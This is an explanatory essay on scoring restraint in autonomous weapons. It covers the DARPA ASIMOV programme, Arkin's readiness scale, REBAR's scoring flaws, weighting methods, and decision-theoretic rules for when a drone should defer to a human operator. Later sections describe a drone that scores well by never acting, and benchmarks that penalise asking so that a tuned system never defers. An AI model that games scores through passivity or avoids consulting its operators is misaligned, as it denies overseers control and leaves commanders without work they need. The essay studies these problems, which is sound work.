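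The time a weapon allows for checking is also a legal matter. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't choose a faster way of attacking and then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. One of its examples is Project ASGARD, a prototype the British army tested at a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it could double the army's lethality by cutting the time needed to find and attack a target from hours or days to minutes. The briefing is about software that helps people choose targets, not autonomous weapons, but the argument applies to both. A trial that rewards only speed encourages designers to remove the moments in which a person or a machine might find a reason to stop.

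Armed forces also have selfish reasons to value restraint. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the American think tank CNAS, cites an analysis that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentified targets. Misidentification is also a leading cause of attacks on friendly troops, so a drone that waits for a clearer picture may save soldiers on its own side. Human operators made most of the mistakes in Afghanistan, which is why CNAS expects better automated identification to reduce mistaken attacks on both civilians and friendly troops.

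The Pentagon has already declined to field a promising weapon because of this risk. It developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. The weapon could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. According to CNAS, tests were successful, but defence leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially on longer missions or over larger areas. A data link would have let the weapon request instructions, but it would have added cost and created new vulnerabilities. In effect, the officials set a fixed limit on the risk of unintended attacks, and destroying more launchers could not make up for exceeding it.

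Restraint can also keep a conflict from spreading. *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) describes rules of engagement as a control system that connects individual decisions to use force with strategy, law and escalation management. A strike that ignored a commander's ban on attacks near a border might bring a neutral country into the war.

For decades, American doctrine has treated restraint as useful in its own right. Restraint became a principle of "military operations other than war" by 1990 and is now one of the 12 principles of joint operations, alongside older ones such as mass and surprise. Just Security adds that the doctrine includes legitimacy, which depends partly on whether civilians in the area think an operation is lawful and right. On this view, a wrongful engagement damages the mission itself, because local people who have lost trust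 in a force are less likely to help it.

The NATO-led force in Afghanistan tested the idea from February 2010 with a policy of "courageous restraint", which favoured non-lethal methods around civilians even in very difficult situations. *Not Business as Usual*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that the policy, encouraged by General Stanley McChrystal, drew heavy criticism and that General David Petraeus later revised it. The two commanders wanted different amounts of restraint in the same war and under the same law. Their disagreement doesn't show which of them was right, but it is a reason to let commanders adjust how much weight restraint carries.

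Armed forces also test restraint in people. Australia's Royal Military College at Duntroon tests whether trainees keep to ethical rules under extreme fatigue and stress. A machine doesn't feel fear or exhaustion, and Arkin argues that it has no right to self-defence either, so it can put civilians' lives ahead of its own survival. A soldier who waits to see whether an approaching car will stop may die, but if a patrol drone waits, only the drone is at risk. A gun that defends a crewed ship is different, because the crew may die if it waits.

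### Passivity, missed targets and commanders

The objection that a drone that never took off would spare every civilian is stronger under some formulas than others. If restraint is a higher-ranked goal, a drone that stays in its hangar beats both drones in the trial. Under a fixed constraint with a limit of zero, only the hangar drone passes. Under a weighted term, it beats the cautious drone only if hitting a civilian vehicle counts for more than 70 trucks. A fixed constraint can exclude the hangar drone if it is combined with a minimum for T, but a strict ranking with restraint on top can exclude it only by giving up the rule that restraint always comes first.

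Missed engagements also lead to deaths. A truck that gets through may supply guns that shell a town, and a missile launcher that escapes can fire again. Evaluators can account for this by subtracting points for each truck a drone misses, though this is mathematically equivalent to raising the value of each truck destroyed. If each missed truck subtracts one point, then under the earlier penalty of 10, the aggressive drone's score falls from 50 to 40 and the other drone's falls from 60 to 30, so the aggressive drone wins again.

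The penalty for missing a valid target should vary with the circumstances, however. A drone that holds fire can often attack later, or another weapon can, but nobody can reverse a strike on a family car. Missing a truck that will pass three more checkpoints matters less than missing one about to reach the front. There may be no second chance to stop a missile seconds from a ship. Asking an operator can reduce both mistaken strikes and missed targets, but it adds delay and workload.

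Some officers would object to giving a machine credit for restraint at all, because deciding how much force to use is a commander's job. Rules of engagement begin with national standing rules, and Just Security quotes a retired general who wrote that as many as nine lower levels of command may add detail to them. A drone that adds its own restraint could leave a unit undefended after its commander has accepted the risk of an attack.

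This objection is right about who should set the standard, but it doesn't rule out measuring whether a drone meets it. *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019), a study financed by the Dutch defence ministry, recommends building core rules and the principles of humanitarian law into a system while letting commanders add rules for each mission. Evaluators could then score the drone against those rules. They would credit it for staying within the commander's limits and count a missed engagement if it refused a lawful attack that the commander wanted.

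### Credit only where restraint is called for

Supporters of counting restraint as success can answer the passivity objection by giving credit for restraint only in situations that call for it. A drone would then get no credit for easy cases such as sparing buses, or for holding fire on a lone enemy truck that it had orders to destroy.

This reply doesn't solve the problem of the drone in the hangar. If 50 situations in a trial call for restraint, that drone holds fire in all 50 and gets full marks. The reply works only if the evaluator also counts what happens when a situation calls for an attack. One way to count both is to test the drone on pairs of scenes. For example, the first scene could show a military truck alone on a road, and the second the same truck among farm workers, where the rules forbid an attack. The drone passes only if it attacks in the first scene and holds fire in the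 second. A drone that never fires or always fires fails every pair, and one that fires at random half the time passes only about a quarter.

Evaluators also have to decide which situations call for restraint. They should judge each decision on the evidence that a properly working system would have had at the time, because what is discovered later isn't always a fair guide. Suppose a drone spares a vehicle marked as an ambulance that later proves to have been carrying shells. Holding fire was right given what anyone could have known. If the same drone spares an unmarked truck because its camera was dirty, that is an equipment fault, even if the truck turns out to be civilian.

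Proportionality is harder to test because experienced officers may disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive. A test can leave out scenarios where they are evenly split, but it will then measure restraint only in the easier cases.

### "Maximum lethality" and its critics

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, thinks American forces have been restrained too much. In a September 2025 speech to generals and admirals, reproduced in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *READ: Hegseth’s Speech to Generals and Admirals*, he promised "just common sense, maximum lethality, and authority for warfighters" in place of "overbearing" rules of engagement. His argument was mainly about people and military culture. He said officers who fear for their careers "execute not to lose instead of to win", and that an honest mistake should not follow someone for an entire career. He wanted leaders close to the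 fighting to have more authority. He also said a country should go to war sparingly and then use overwhelming force.

In March 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, Hegseth said "We fight to win and we don't waste time, or lives", according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Makes Shocking Admission on How Iran Strikes Are Operating*. His remark implies that rules which slow an attack can also prolong a war and get people killed. By September 2026 he was applying his programme to machines as well as troops, announcing a four-star command for autonomous and robotic systems, according to AP's *Hegseth confirms the US military will cut 20% of its generals*.

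Human Rights Watch argues from the law, insisting in *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) that rules of engagement must always comply with the laws of war. Hegseth's remarks alone worried the organisation less than their combination with his actions, such as replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolishing teams meant to limit civilian harm. Verity Coyle, its deputy director for crisis, conflict and arms, told Common Dreams in April that "a sole focus on achieving maximum lethality is inherently incompatible with civilian protection" (*As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*). She called for safeguards that assess proportionality and guarantee a distinction between civilians and combatants.

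Coyle objects to a *sole* focus on lethality, which leaves room for a formula that maximises destroyed targets within a strict legal limit. Hegseth's complaint about overbearing rules could fit the same formula if he wanted to remove only restrictions that go beyond the law. But Just Security also quotes him calling for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", which raises doubt about how firm a limit he would want. Jim Mattis, one of his predecessors, saw less conflict between the two aims. He wrote in 2018 that greater lethality required a more disciplined force, and called discipline "a competitive edge".

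The war with Iran gives some reason to doubt that lethality is a good measure of effectiveness. Seven months into the war, Hegseth was still saying that American forces had destroyed Iran's navy, air force and defence systems. Yet AP described a stalemate over the Strait of Hormuz, with Iran still able to strike ships and launch missiles and drones at American and allied bases. Destroying many targets had not ended Iran's ability to attack, though a more restrained campaign might not have ended it either.

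*From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that Hegseth's retreat from earlier work on civilian harm has contributed to more civilian casualties. It cites an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people, including 120 children. A single strike can't establish what the abandoned safeguards would have prevented. But any limit on civilian harm, however lenient, depends on people who investigate that harm and have the authority to act on what they find. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States sent no delegation when allied governments met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 to discuss protecting civilians in combat, even though it had co-founded the effort.

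## How can restraint be scored?

The formulas for the two drones on the ammunition road used only two counts, trucks destroyed and civilian vehicles hit. A test of a real weapon would also have to record behaviour that appears in neither count, such as breaking off an attack or moving to another target. It should give more credit for holding fire in a confusing scene than in an empty one. Much of the public work on such scores comes from one American research programme, which has paid arms manufacturers, software companies and a university to try different methods.

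### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

In January 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, invited proposals for a programme called ASIMOV. (Google DeepMind has a separate robot-safety benchmark with the same name.) According to DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), the programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. It develops benchmarks and does not build weapons.

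DARPA's model was the Technology Readiness Level, a scale from the 1970s that engineers use to describe how mature a technology is. A similar Autonomy Readiness Level might show that a drone is ready for open desert but not for a town. The Pentagon's five principles for AI require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The contractors had to break each principle down into things a tester can record.

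DARPA calls these recordable things "observables" and suggested about 30 of them. Some concern what the sensors detect, and others concern the surroundings, such as people nearby or zones the weapon must keep out of. The observables that matter most for restraint concern the decision to attack. They include obeying a no-strike list, using proportionate force, foreseeing unintended consequences, and being able to disengage or move to another target. Commander's intent is also on the list, but DARPA left contractors to work out how to observe it.

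A tester who sees only the final decision can't tell whether a drone held fire because it recognised a hospital or because its camera failed. DARPA therefore wanted "test ports", points where testers can read the software's intermediate steps. These require a manufacturer to open up at least part of its code, so a company that sells a drone as a sealed product could not get a full score. For its own programme, DARPA accepted only software that its evaluators could inspect.

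DARPA planned two phases of 12 months each, the second of them optional, and set targets for the benchmarks themselves.

| Measure | Meaning | DARPA's example | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of test situations the benchmark can score accurately | 800 of 1,000, or 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of slightly varied trials that return the same score | 30 of 50, or 60% | 68% | 95% |
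| Compactness | How far the benchmark can shrink and still keep 90% of its first-phase coverage | 100 inputs cut to 40, or 2.5 | None | To be decided |

The repeatability target is easier to meet than it looks because, in DARPA's example, it measures how often a benchmark returns the *same* level, although the table of targets refers to the *correct* level. A benchmark that put every drone at level five would score perfectly for consistency and be useless. Measuring how often the level is correct requires knowing the correct level in advance, and nobody has an independent measurement of ethical readiness to compare with.

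The variations also have to be ethically irrelevant, such as simulating the same scene in radar instead of infrared. Adding a child to the scene is a small change, but it may change the right decision.

Keeping the set of observables small also risks removing a measure of restraint. An observable that rarely changes the overall score looks removable, and disengaging from an attack may be one of these if few test scenes require it.

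In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX's research centre, Saab's American company, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Australia. Deane-Peter Baker leads the UNSW project, which includes researchers from Arizona State University. He said in ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* that earlier international debate had stayed "at a level of generality" and that his team would evaluate particular systems. DARPA had set aside $5 million for the programme in 2024 and $22 million for 2025, according to The New Republic. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

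It is unclear what happened to the programme in 2026. DARPA's programme page, *ASIMOV*, describes the aims but not the progress, and DARPA does not seem to have announced that it began the second phase, finished the work or cancelled the programme. Two full phases starting in December 2024 would end around the end of 2026. Some of the contractors' researchers have described their methods in papers.

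### Scoring above the legal minimum

Ronald Arkin, who built the ethical governor, has proposed one of these methods with Alan Wagner of Penn State and two Lockheed Martin engineers, Leete Skinner and Mark Hoffman. Their paper, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives a weapon a number for each of the five principles, sometimes followed by a letter.

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
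| 0 | The proposed use is illegal |
| 1 | The use meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it |
| 2 and above | Increasing percentage improvements on that minimum |
| A | The weapon deliberately reduces civilian harm and accepts the cost of doing so |
| B | It takes account of honour, which may mean abandoning a lawful attack |
| C | "Jus ad bellum assurance" |
| D | It can help with hard choices, such as whether to fire at a hostile child soldier |

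The meaning of C is uncertain. *Jus ad bellum* is the law on when a state may go to war, and drones don't make that decision. The matching item in the paper's list of ethical concerns is instead about the "hearts and minds" of a population after the fighting ends.

The zero works as a fixed constraint, while the higher numbers give graded credit for restraint that the law doesn't require.

The paper uses an example that Arkin had already used to demonstrate the governor, in which a convoy is near a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor searched for the least harmful way to attack, then allowed or blocked that attack. A readiness score must also measure how far the weapon's choice goes beyond the legal minimum.

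Arkin and colleagues do not publish a score for the convoy, but their definitions suggest what scores different choices might get. A bomb that would wreck the hospital to destroy a few trucks would presumably get 0. A release point that endangered only the people in the taxi could get 1, if a lawyer judged the risk to them proportionate. Following the convoy until it was clear of the taxi might get a higher number, with an A if the drone risked losing the convoy by waiting.

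It is hard to say how much higher, because a "percentage improvement" on legality has no obvious unit. One attack can't be 20% more legal than another, even if it can be expected to kill 20% fewer civilians. The final level also depends on the difficulty of the situation, the weapon's capability as judged from its design and test records, and its behaviour in simulation. Testers settle the first two before any trial begins. The paper gives no formula for combining the three, so a buyer can't check whether impressive design documents could make up for a bad decision beside the hospital.

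The zero applies to a proposed *use*, so the same drone could get 0 beside the hospital and 3 in the desert, and much depends on the officer who chooses where to send it. Cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point have worked on training software that scores the officer instead. According to DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), students decide which tasks to delegate to autonomous weapons in a tactical game, and a statistical model gives their decisions an ethical score.

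### How REBAR turns behaviour into a score

The most complete public calculation comes from Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, short for Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness. DARPA funded the work, Kitware employs several of the authors, and the method uses ASIMOV's five principles and test ports. REBAR breaks each principle down through three further levels:

1. **Principles** are the Pentagon's five, such as "reliable".
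2. **Key attributes** are testable criteria for a principle in a particular mission, such as object detection.
3. **Values, actions and behaviours** are what the system should do to meet an attribute, such as detecting the objects relevant to its task. They are called "behaviours" below.
4. **Observables** are the data that show whether it did so, such as a detection of one specific vehicle.

The principles, attributes, behaviours and observables form a graph in which one item can contribute to several items above it, so a single failure may count against more than one principle. The team used five principles, 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables in its drone experiment.

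To run a test, an engineer describes a mission and a scene in ordinary language, for instance one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away. A language model turns the description into a specification for a simulator. Other software then generates thousands of variations of the specification, and the simulator flies the drone through them and logs what the drone detects and decides.

Each observable is scored pass or fail. In one example, the drone passes if it detects a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it. A pass earns the trial's difficulty score, on a scale up to 100, plus a small adjustment for how far the drone beat the threshold. A drone that detected the vehicle in 90% of those frames would gain an extra 4 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 1.6 points.

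The difficulty comes from a table that converts each condition to the common scale. Diller and colleagues give this example for spotting vehicles from the air:

| Condition | Setting | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time from solar noon | 5 hours | Between 60 and 70 |
| Altitude | 3,000 metres | Between 50 and 60 |
| Fog | Level 2 | 30 |
| Rain | Level 1 | 20 |

The trial's difficulty is cautiously set at 20, the value of the *easiest* condition. If the drone finds the vehicle, light rain may have helped, so the success shouldn't count as evidence that the drone can cope with heavy rain.

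The rule allows less cautious conclusions about failures. A drone that loses a vehicle in the thickest fog, on a dry day at noon, has failed a trial rated 10. Readers could conclude that it can't manage easy conditions, when only some of the conditions were easy. Most of the conditions in this table also concern visibility. If a target were clearly visible but destroying it would pose a real dilemma about proportionality, the trial would rate as easy unless someone added a row for the dilemma.

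### A two-run calculation

Scores then move up the graph. A behaviour takes the lowest score among the observables the drone passed, and an attribute takes the lowest score among its behaviours. Failed items get no score and are left out of this comparison, but they lower a second figure, called confidence, which is the share of items passed.

Diller and colleagues illustrate this with one attribute that has two behaviours. The first behaviour depends on two observables, with difficulties of 30 and 80, and the second depends on one, with a difficulty of 50. The drone passes all three observables in the first run but fails the easiest one in the second run.

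| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observable 1 (difficulty 30) | Pass: 30 | Fail: no score |
| Observable 2 (difficulty 80) | Pass: 80 | Pass: 80 |
| Behaviour 1 | Lower of 30 and 80 = **30**, confidence 100% | 80 is the only score left = **80**, confidence 50% |
| Observable 3 (difficulty 50) | Pass: 50 | Pass: 50 |
| Behaviour 2 | **50**, confidence 100% | **50**, confidence 100% |
| Attribute | Lower of 30 and 50 = **30**, confidence 3/3 = 100% | Lower of 80 and 50 = **50**, confidence 2/3 = 66.7% |

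The final figures are averages over the two runs:

Score = (30 + 50) ÷ 2 = 40

Confidence = (100% + 66.7%) ÷ 2 = 83.3%

By failing the easiest observable in the second run, the drone *raised* its score for the attribute from 30 to 50. Its confidence fell, so the failure does leave a trace, but the headline number moved the wrong way. The effect gets stronger if a drone fails consistently. Under the same rules, three drones that behaved the same way in every run would come out like this:

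| Drone's record | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all three observables | 30 | 100% |
| Fails the one rated 30 | 50 | 66.7% |
| Fails the ones rated 30 and 50 | 80 | 33.3% |

A buyer who ranked these drones by score alone would choose the worst one. Diller and colleagues chose the method because it tracks successes and failures separately, but an official who copies only the score into a procurement summary leaves out the information about failure.

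The drone passed the observable rated 30 only half the time, and no run produced a score of 40. Yet even with both figures, "a score of 40 with 83.3% confidence" sounds as if the drone can handle situations up to difficulty 40 about five times out of six. A commander would learn more from the pass rate for each observable, especially for any that involve people near the target.

The published formula for confidence also differs from the worked example. The formula takes the share of items directly below an attribute that have a score. In the second run both behaviours have one, because the first behaviour still has its score of 80, so the formula gives 2/2, or 100%. The example counts observables instead and gets 2/3. If testers programmed the formula as written, the failed observable would raise the attribute's score without lowering its confidence.

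### The drone that marked targets near bystanders

The team's demonstration used a simple four-rotor drone that searches an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reports or marks what it finds. They created 215 versions of the mission by varying the direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, how many civilians were present and how close they were. The versions fell into 12 levels of difficulty.

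Diller and colleagues report on five attributes of the drone. It did well at recognising bystanders, recognising enemy people and vehicles, and detecting objects in general, and it accomplished its mission in a high share of runs. Confidence was low on the fifth attribute, not marking targets near bystanders, even in versions rated as easy. Diller and colleagues conclude that the drone should not go anywhere likely to have civilian bystanders.

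A test that recorded only detections and completed missions would have passed this drone. The drone was good at telling civilians from military targets, and it marked the targets despite recognising the bystanders, so poor recognition was not the main cause of the failure.

The likely reason is that none of the conditions the paper lists for engaging a target concerns bystanders. The conditions are that the drone's detection confidence is high enough, that it has observed the object from several angles and that it has labelled the object consistently. The experiment shows that REBAR can detect when a drone has no working rule about people nearby, which is fairly easy to do. It doesn't yet show that REBAR can rank two drones that both have such a rule but apply it with different degrees of care. That would take trials of several systems, which the team plans.

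Reporting mission accomplishment beside restraint helps readers notice a drone that never leaves its hangar. That drone would presumably pass every observable about not marking targets near bystanders, but it would fail the mission every time. The failed items would drop out of the score again higher up the graph, where attributes merge into a principle.

### Who chooses the observables and the weights?

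REBAR has no explicit weights, but the choice of observables works much like weighting. Suppose an attribute rests on ten observables, nine about detecting vehicles and one about bystanders. A drone that marks a target beside bystanders in every run, but does everything else right, still gets 90% confidence. If the designers split the bystander observable into nine, for different distances and crowd sizes, the same drone could get only 50%.

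REBAR also leaves the difficulty tables for the end user to adjust. In the example above, changing the value for light rain from 20 to 60 would raise the trial's difficulty to 30, the value for fog. Every drone that passed would gain ten points without any change to its software. Such a change can be justified, since light rain may blind one sensor and barely affect another. But a buyer comparing two drones needs to know that their testers used the same tables.

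Explicit weights can by themselves decide the result. In the UNSW study of simulated command, Akay and colleagues compared two scenarios for using an autonomous weapon, one mainly about protecting friendly forces and the other more ethically complex. They gave each scenario average marks for force protection and proportionality, then used three methods to set the weights.

| Weighting method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 (marks 15 and 4) | Scenario 2 (marks 8 and 10) |
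|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the simulated results | 0.54 | 0.46 | **9.94** | 8.92 |
| Comparison with the other attribute | 0.50 | 0.50 | **9.5** | 9.0 |
| Comparison with an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | **9.86** |

The weapon seems better suited to the first scenario under both purely statistical methods, and to the second once an expert is involved. Akay and colleagues take this as evidence that human judgement should be part of the process. But their third method uses that judgement oddly, giving an attribute more weight the further the simulation departs from what the expert expected. Proportionality got 93% of the weight because the expert had misjudged how its variation would divide between the scenarios. If the expert had guessed exactly right, its weight would have been zero. Asking the expert directly how much proportionality matters would be simpler and easier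 to defend.

Sometimes the choice of weights doesn't affect the ranking. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores human control over cyber operations on five dimensions. No documented incident scores above 0.70 on any dimension, while a hypothetical well-controlled operation scores at least 0.85 on all of them, so it ranks first whatever the weights. Evaluators comparing drones could first check whether one is better on every observable, in which case they don't need to settle the weights.

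The same study also warns that an average can hide a serious weakness. An operation with full marks on four dimensions and 0.60 on the fifth scores 0.88 overall, just above the pass mark of 0.875.

Some choices have to be made before any weights are set. REBAR's drone lost points for marking targets near bystanders. If a mark starts an attack, leaving it out is restraint, but if it only tells an operator where a radar is, leaving it out hides something the operator may need to know. In that case, a better drone would report both the radar and the people beside it. Whoever writes the observable has to decide which behavior the commander wants.

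In ASIMOV's first phase, the contractors chose their own initial test situations, and a government evaluation team and an outside advisory group on ethics, law and society could add others. DARPA also asked the contractors to justify their weights, and expected the eventual military users to decide how many conditions a benchmark should cover. American money paid for the Arkin, REBAR and UNSW work, so the UNSW study, though Australian, is not evidence that another government developed its own approach.

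Critics pointed out that some of the contractors make weapons. A philosopher from a rejected team told The New Republic that paying Raytheon, part of RTX, to work out the ethics of AI weapons was "kind of an Onion headline", a reference to the satirical newspaper. Asked about contractors setting the ethical terms for their own weapons, Peter Asaro, vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, replied, "I mean, they do anyway." A manufacturer has an obvious interest in observables that its own products pass. Outside checks would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it, and DARPA planned for government evaluators to test the benchmarks and for outside technical experts to examine them.

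Asaro's deeper objection is that ethics "isn't quantitative" and that people develop moral character by making poor decisions and learning from them. This is a strong objection to any claim that a number measures a machine's morality, but a weaker one to counting how often a drone marks a target within 50 metres of a civilian, because that requires no theory of character. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, defended the research as a way to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics.

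The rules behind a score can also change. ASIMOV's second phase was supposed to include attack decisions that comply with Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon was rewriting in July 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*. If the new version changes what a weapon must do at its limits, some of the right answers will change. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that building and updating the graph takes a lot of work by people who understand both robotics and the military task, and language models can't yet do it reliably.

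### What simulation leaves out

DARPA accepted from the start that synthetic data can't fully reproduce what real sensors pick up. It considered this acceptable because ASIMOV was meant to examine how weapons reason about ethical situations, and other tests can measure how well they recognise objects. REBAR tests reasoning separately by replacing the drone's own vision with correct labels from the simulator. If the drone still marks a target beside a crowd, the error must come from its reasoning.

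Testing a drone's decisions separately from its vision, by giving it perfect labels, helps engineers find faults, but the resulting restraint score would be too generous for a commander to rely on. The CNAS report linked many civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentified targets, and a drone with perfect labels can't misidentify anyone. Testers would need to run the same scenes with the drone's real vision software and publish both results. DARPA intended to go further in the second phase and compare simulated scenes with data from real sensors in the field. Even then, the results might not carry over to combat.

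Hardware is even harder to include. Diller and colleagues say that REBAR can't use simulation to quantify the reliability of a physical kill switch or a machine's physical resistance to enemy tampering. Both affect the ability to disengage, one of the observables that DARPA listed in 2024. A simulator can record that the software ordered the drone to break off, but engineers have to test the actual drone to find out whether the order reaches the weapon.

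## When should a system ask a human instead of deciding itself?

A restraint score can show that a drone referred a decision to its operator, but the tester also needs a standard for whether it should have, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't supply one. One possible standard, from decision theory, is that a system should ask a person when the benefit of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of getting it. Most of the theory comes from academic research on software assistants and robots, not weapons. It applies when a system defers because it is unsure, but a system that has no authority to attack must refer the decision however sure it is about the target.

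### The reject option and learning to defer

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a program that sorts things into categories should decline to answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, restate Chow's rule in a survey of how AI agents estimate their own reliability. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs λ, a number between zero and one half. The program should decline when

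Probability of its most likely answer < 1 − λ

If declining costs 0.1, the program should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. This is the "reject option".

A weapon needs something more elaborate. Chow's rule charges the same for every mistake, and it ignores what happens to a case after the program declines it. A drone's query goes to an operator, who can also be wrong. "Learning to defer", which researchers developed from 2018, brings that person into the calculation. The designer looks for the decisions and the deferral rule that make the following as small as possible, averaged over all cases:

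(1 − r(x)) × ℓ(f(x), y) + r(x) × [ℓ(m(x), y) + c]

- x is the case, meaning everything the sensors report about a possible target.
- y is the truth about it, such as "valid target".
- f(x) is the system's decision and m(x) is the human's.
- ℓ is the loss, or what a decision costs given the truth.
- r(x) is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it decides for itself.
- c is the cost of asking.

The total is smallest when the system defers in exactly those cases where its own expected loss is greater than the human's plus c.

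A system should ask when the operator is likely to improve the decision, which is different from asking whenever it is unsure. If fog has blurred the only image of a vehicle, the operator will see the same grey shape, and asking may not help. A drone that is fairly confident should still ask if the operator has a radio report it lacks. Simple confidence thresholds can therefore go wrong even for a single decision. Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that some common training methods based on confidence can miss the best deferral rule even with unlimited data.

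### A worked example

Suppose a wrongful engagement costs 100 and a missed engagement costs 10. The operator makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, whether or not the target is valid, and asking costs 1. Correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the probability that the target is valid. The drone has three options, with these expected losses:

Hold fire = 10p

Engage = 100(1 − p)

Ask = 0.05 × 10p + 0.05 × 100(1 − p) + 1 = 6 − 4.5p

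Holding fire is better than asking when

10p < 6 − 4.5p, so 14.5p < 6, so p < 0.41

Engaging is better than asking when

100 − 100p < 6 − 4.5p, so 94 < 95.5p, so p > 0.98

The drone should hold fire below about 0.41, ask between 0.41 and 0.98, and engage above 0.98.

| p | Hold | Engage | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 80.0 | 5.1 | Hold |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 40.0 | 3.3 | Ask |
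| 0.95 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 1.7 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Engage |

Asking about an obviously civilian vehicle is risky here. When p is close to zero, asking has an expected loss of 6, 5 of it from the chance that the operator wrongly approves the attack. Real operators probably make fewer mistakes on easy cases, but asking about a bus still gives them an opportunity to approve an attack on it.

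Now suppose that the target is about to escape, and delay raises the cost of asking from 1 to 8. The expected loss from asking becomes 13 − 4.5p, and the same algebra gives

Hold if 14.5p < 13, so p < 0.90

Engage if 87 < 95.5p, so p > 0.91

The drone should now ask only when the probability is between 0.90 and 0.91. If the penalty for asking is 9, it should never ask, and should hold fire below 100/110, or about 0.91, and engage above it. Asking stops being worthwhile at a penalty of about 8.2, which is the most this operator's answer can be worth.

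The operator's accuracy also affects when the drone should ask. With the penalty for asking back at 1, an operator who errs 30% of the time is still worth consulting when p is between 0.84 and 0.95, because the drone's own choice has the highest expected loss there. At a 45% error rate, asking is never worthwhile. Real operators' error rates have to be measured, and the penalty for asking also depends on how busy they are. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the best policy stops deferring once the queue for the experts reaches a threshold.

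Whoever designs a test also sets the penalties for asking and for making mistakes, sometimes by accident. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that benchmarks for AI agents reward guessing, because an agent that guesses a missing detail may get credit while one that pauses to check may run out of turns. They cite an earlier finding that some graders give the same zero to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. Such a grader penalizes asking as heavily as the worst possible mistake, so a drone tuned to score well on that kind of test would never ask.

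### When the system's confidence is wrong

All of this depends on p being **calibrated**, meaning that the system's stated probabilities match what happens. For example, 90% of the vehicles it rates at 0.9 should be valid targets. A miscalibrated system can do harm even if it follows the rule perfectly.

Suppose the drone reports a 0.99 probability that each vehicle in a group is a valid target, but only 90% are. It engages, with an expected loss of 10 per vehicle, when asking would have reduced that to about 2. If it instead reports 0.90 when the true figure is 0.99, it asks needlessly, and the expected loss is about 1.5 instead of 1. In this example, the added loss from overconfidence is about 15 times that from underconfidence, so a tester who reports only the size of the error omits its direction, which is more important.

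A sensor's accuracy is also easily mistaken for p. The drone on the ammunition road was 95% accurate, but for the 68 vehicles it labelled as ammunition trucks, p was only 19/68, or about 0.28, so under the rule it should have held fire. If half the traffic had been ammunition trucks, p would have been 0.95 with the same camera and label, and the drone should have asked. If testers calibrate a drone on one road, its estimate of p can be badly wrong on another road with a different mix of traffic, even if its equipment hasn't changed.

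Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, can be low even when a drone is badly overconfident about the targets it would attack. It sorts predictions into groups, measures the gap between predicted probability and actual frequency in each, and averages the gaps weighted by group size. Suppose a drone assesses 1,000 vehicles. It gives accurate, low probabilities of being a valid target for 980 of them and rates the other 20 at 0.99, though only 15 of those are valid. Its expected calibration error is 20/1,000 × (0.99 − 0.75), or less than half a percentage point, yet it would attack all 20, and a quarter of those attacks would be wrongful. Testers therefore need to report calibration separately near the thresholds where the drone's decision changes.

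Lin and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested four language models on tasks of up to 50 steps. Averaging over whole tasks could hide overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. The models' stated confidence also did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

Good calibration isn't sufficient either, because the drone must also be able to tell vehicles apart. A drone that rated every vehicle on the ammunition road at 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated, since 2% of them were ammunition trucks, but it would never fire or ask a human.

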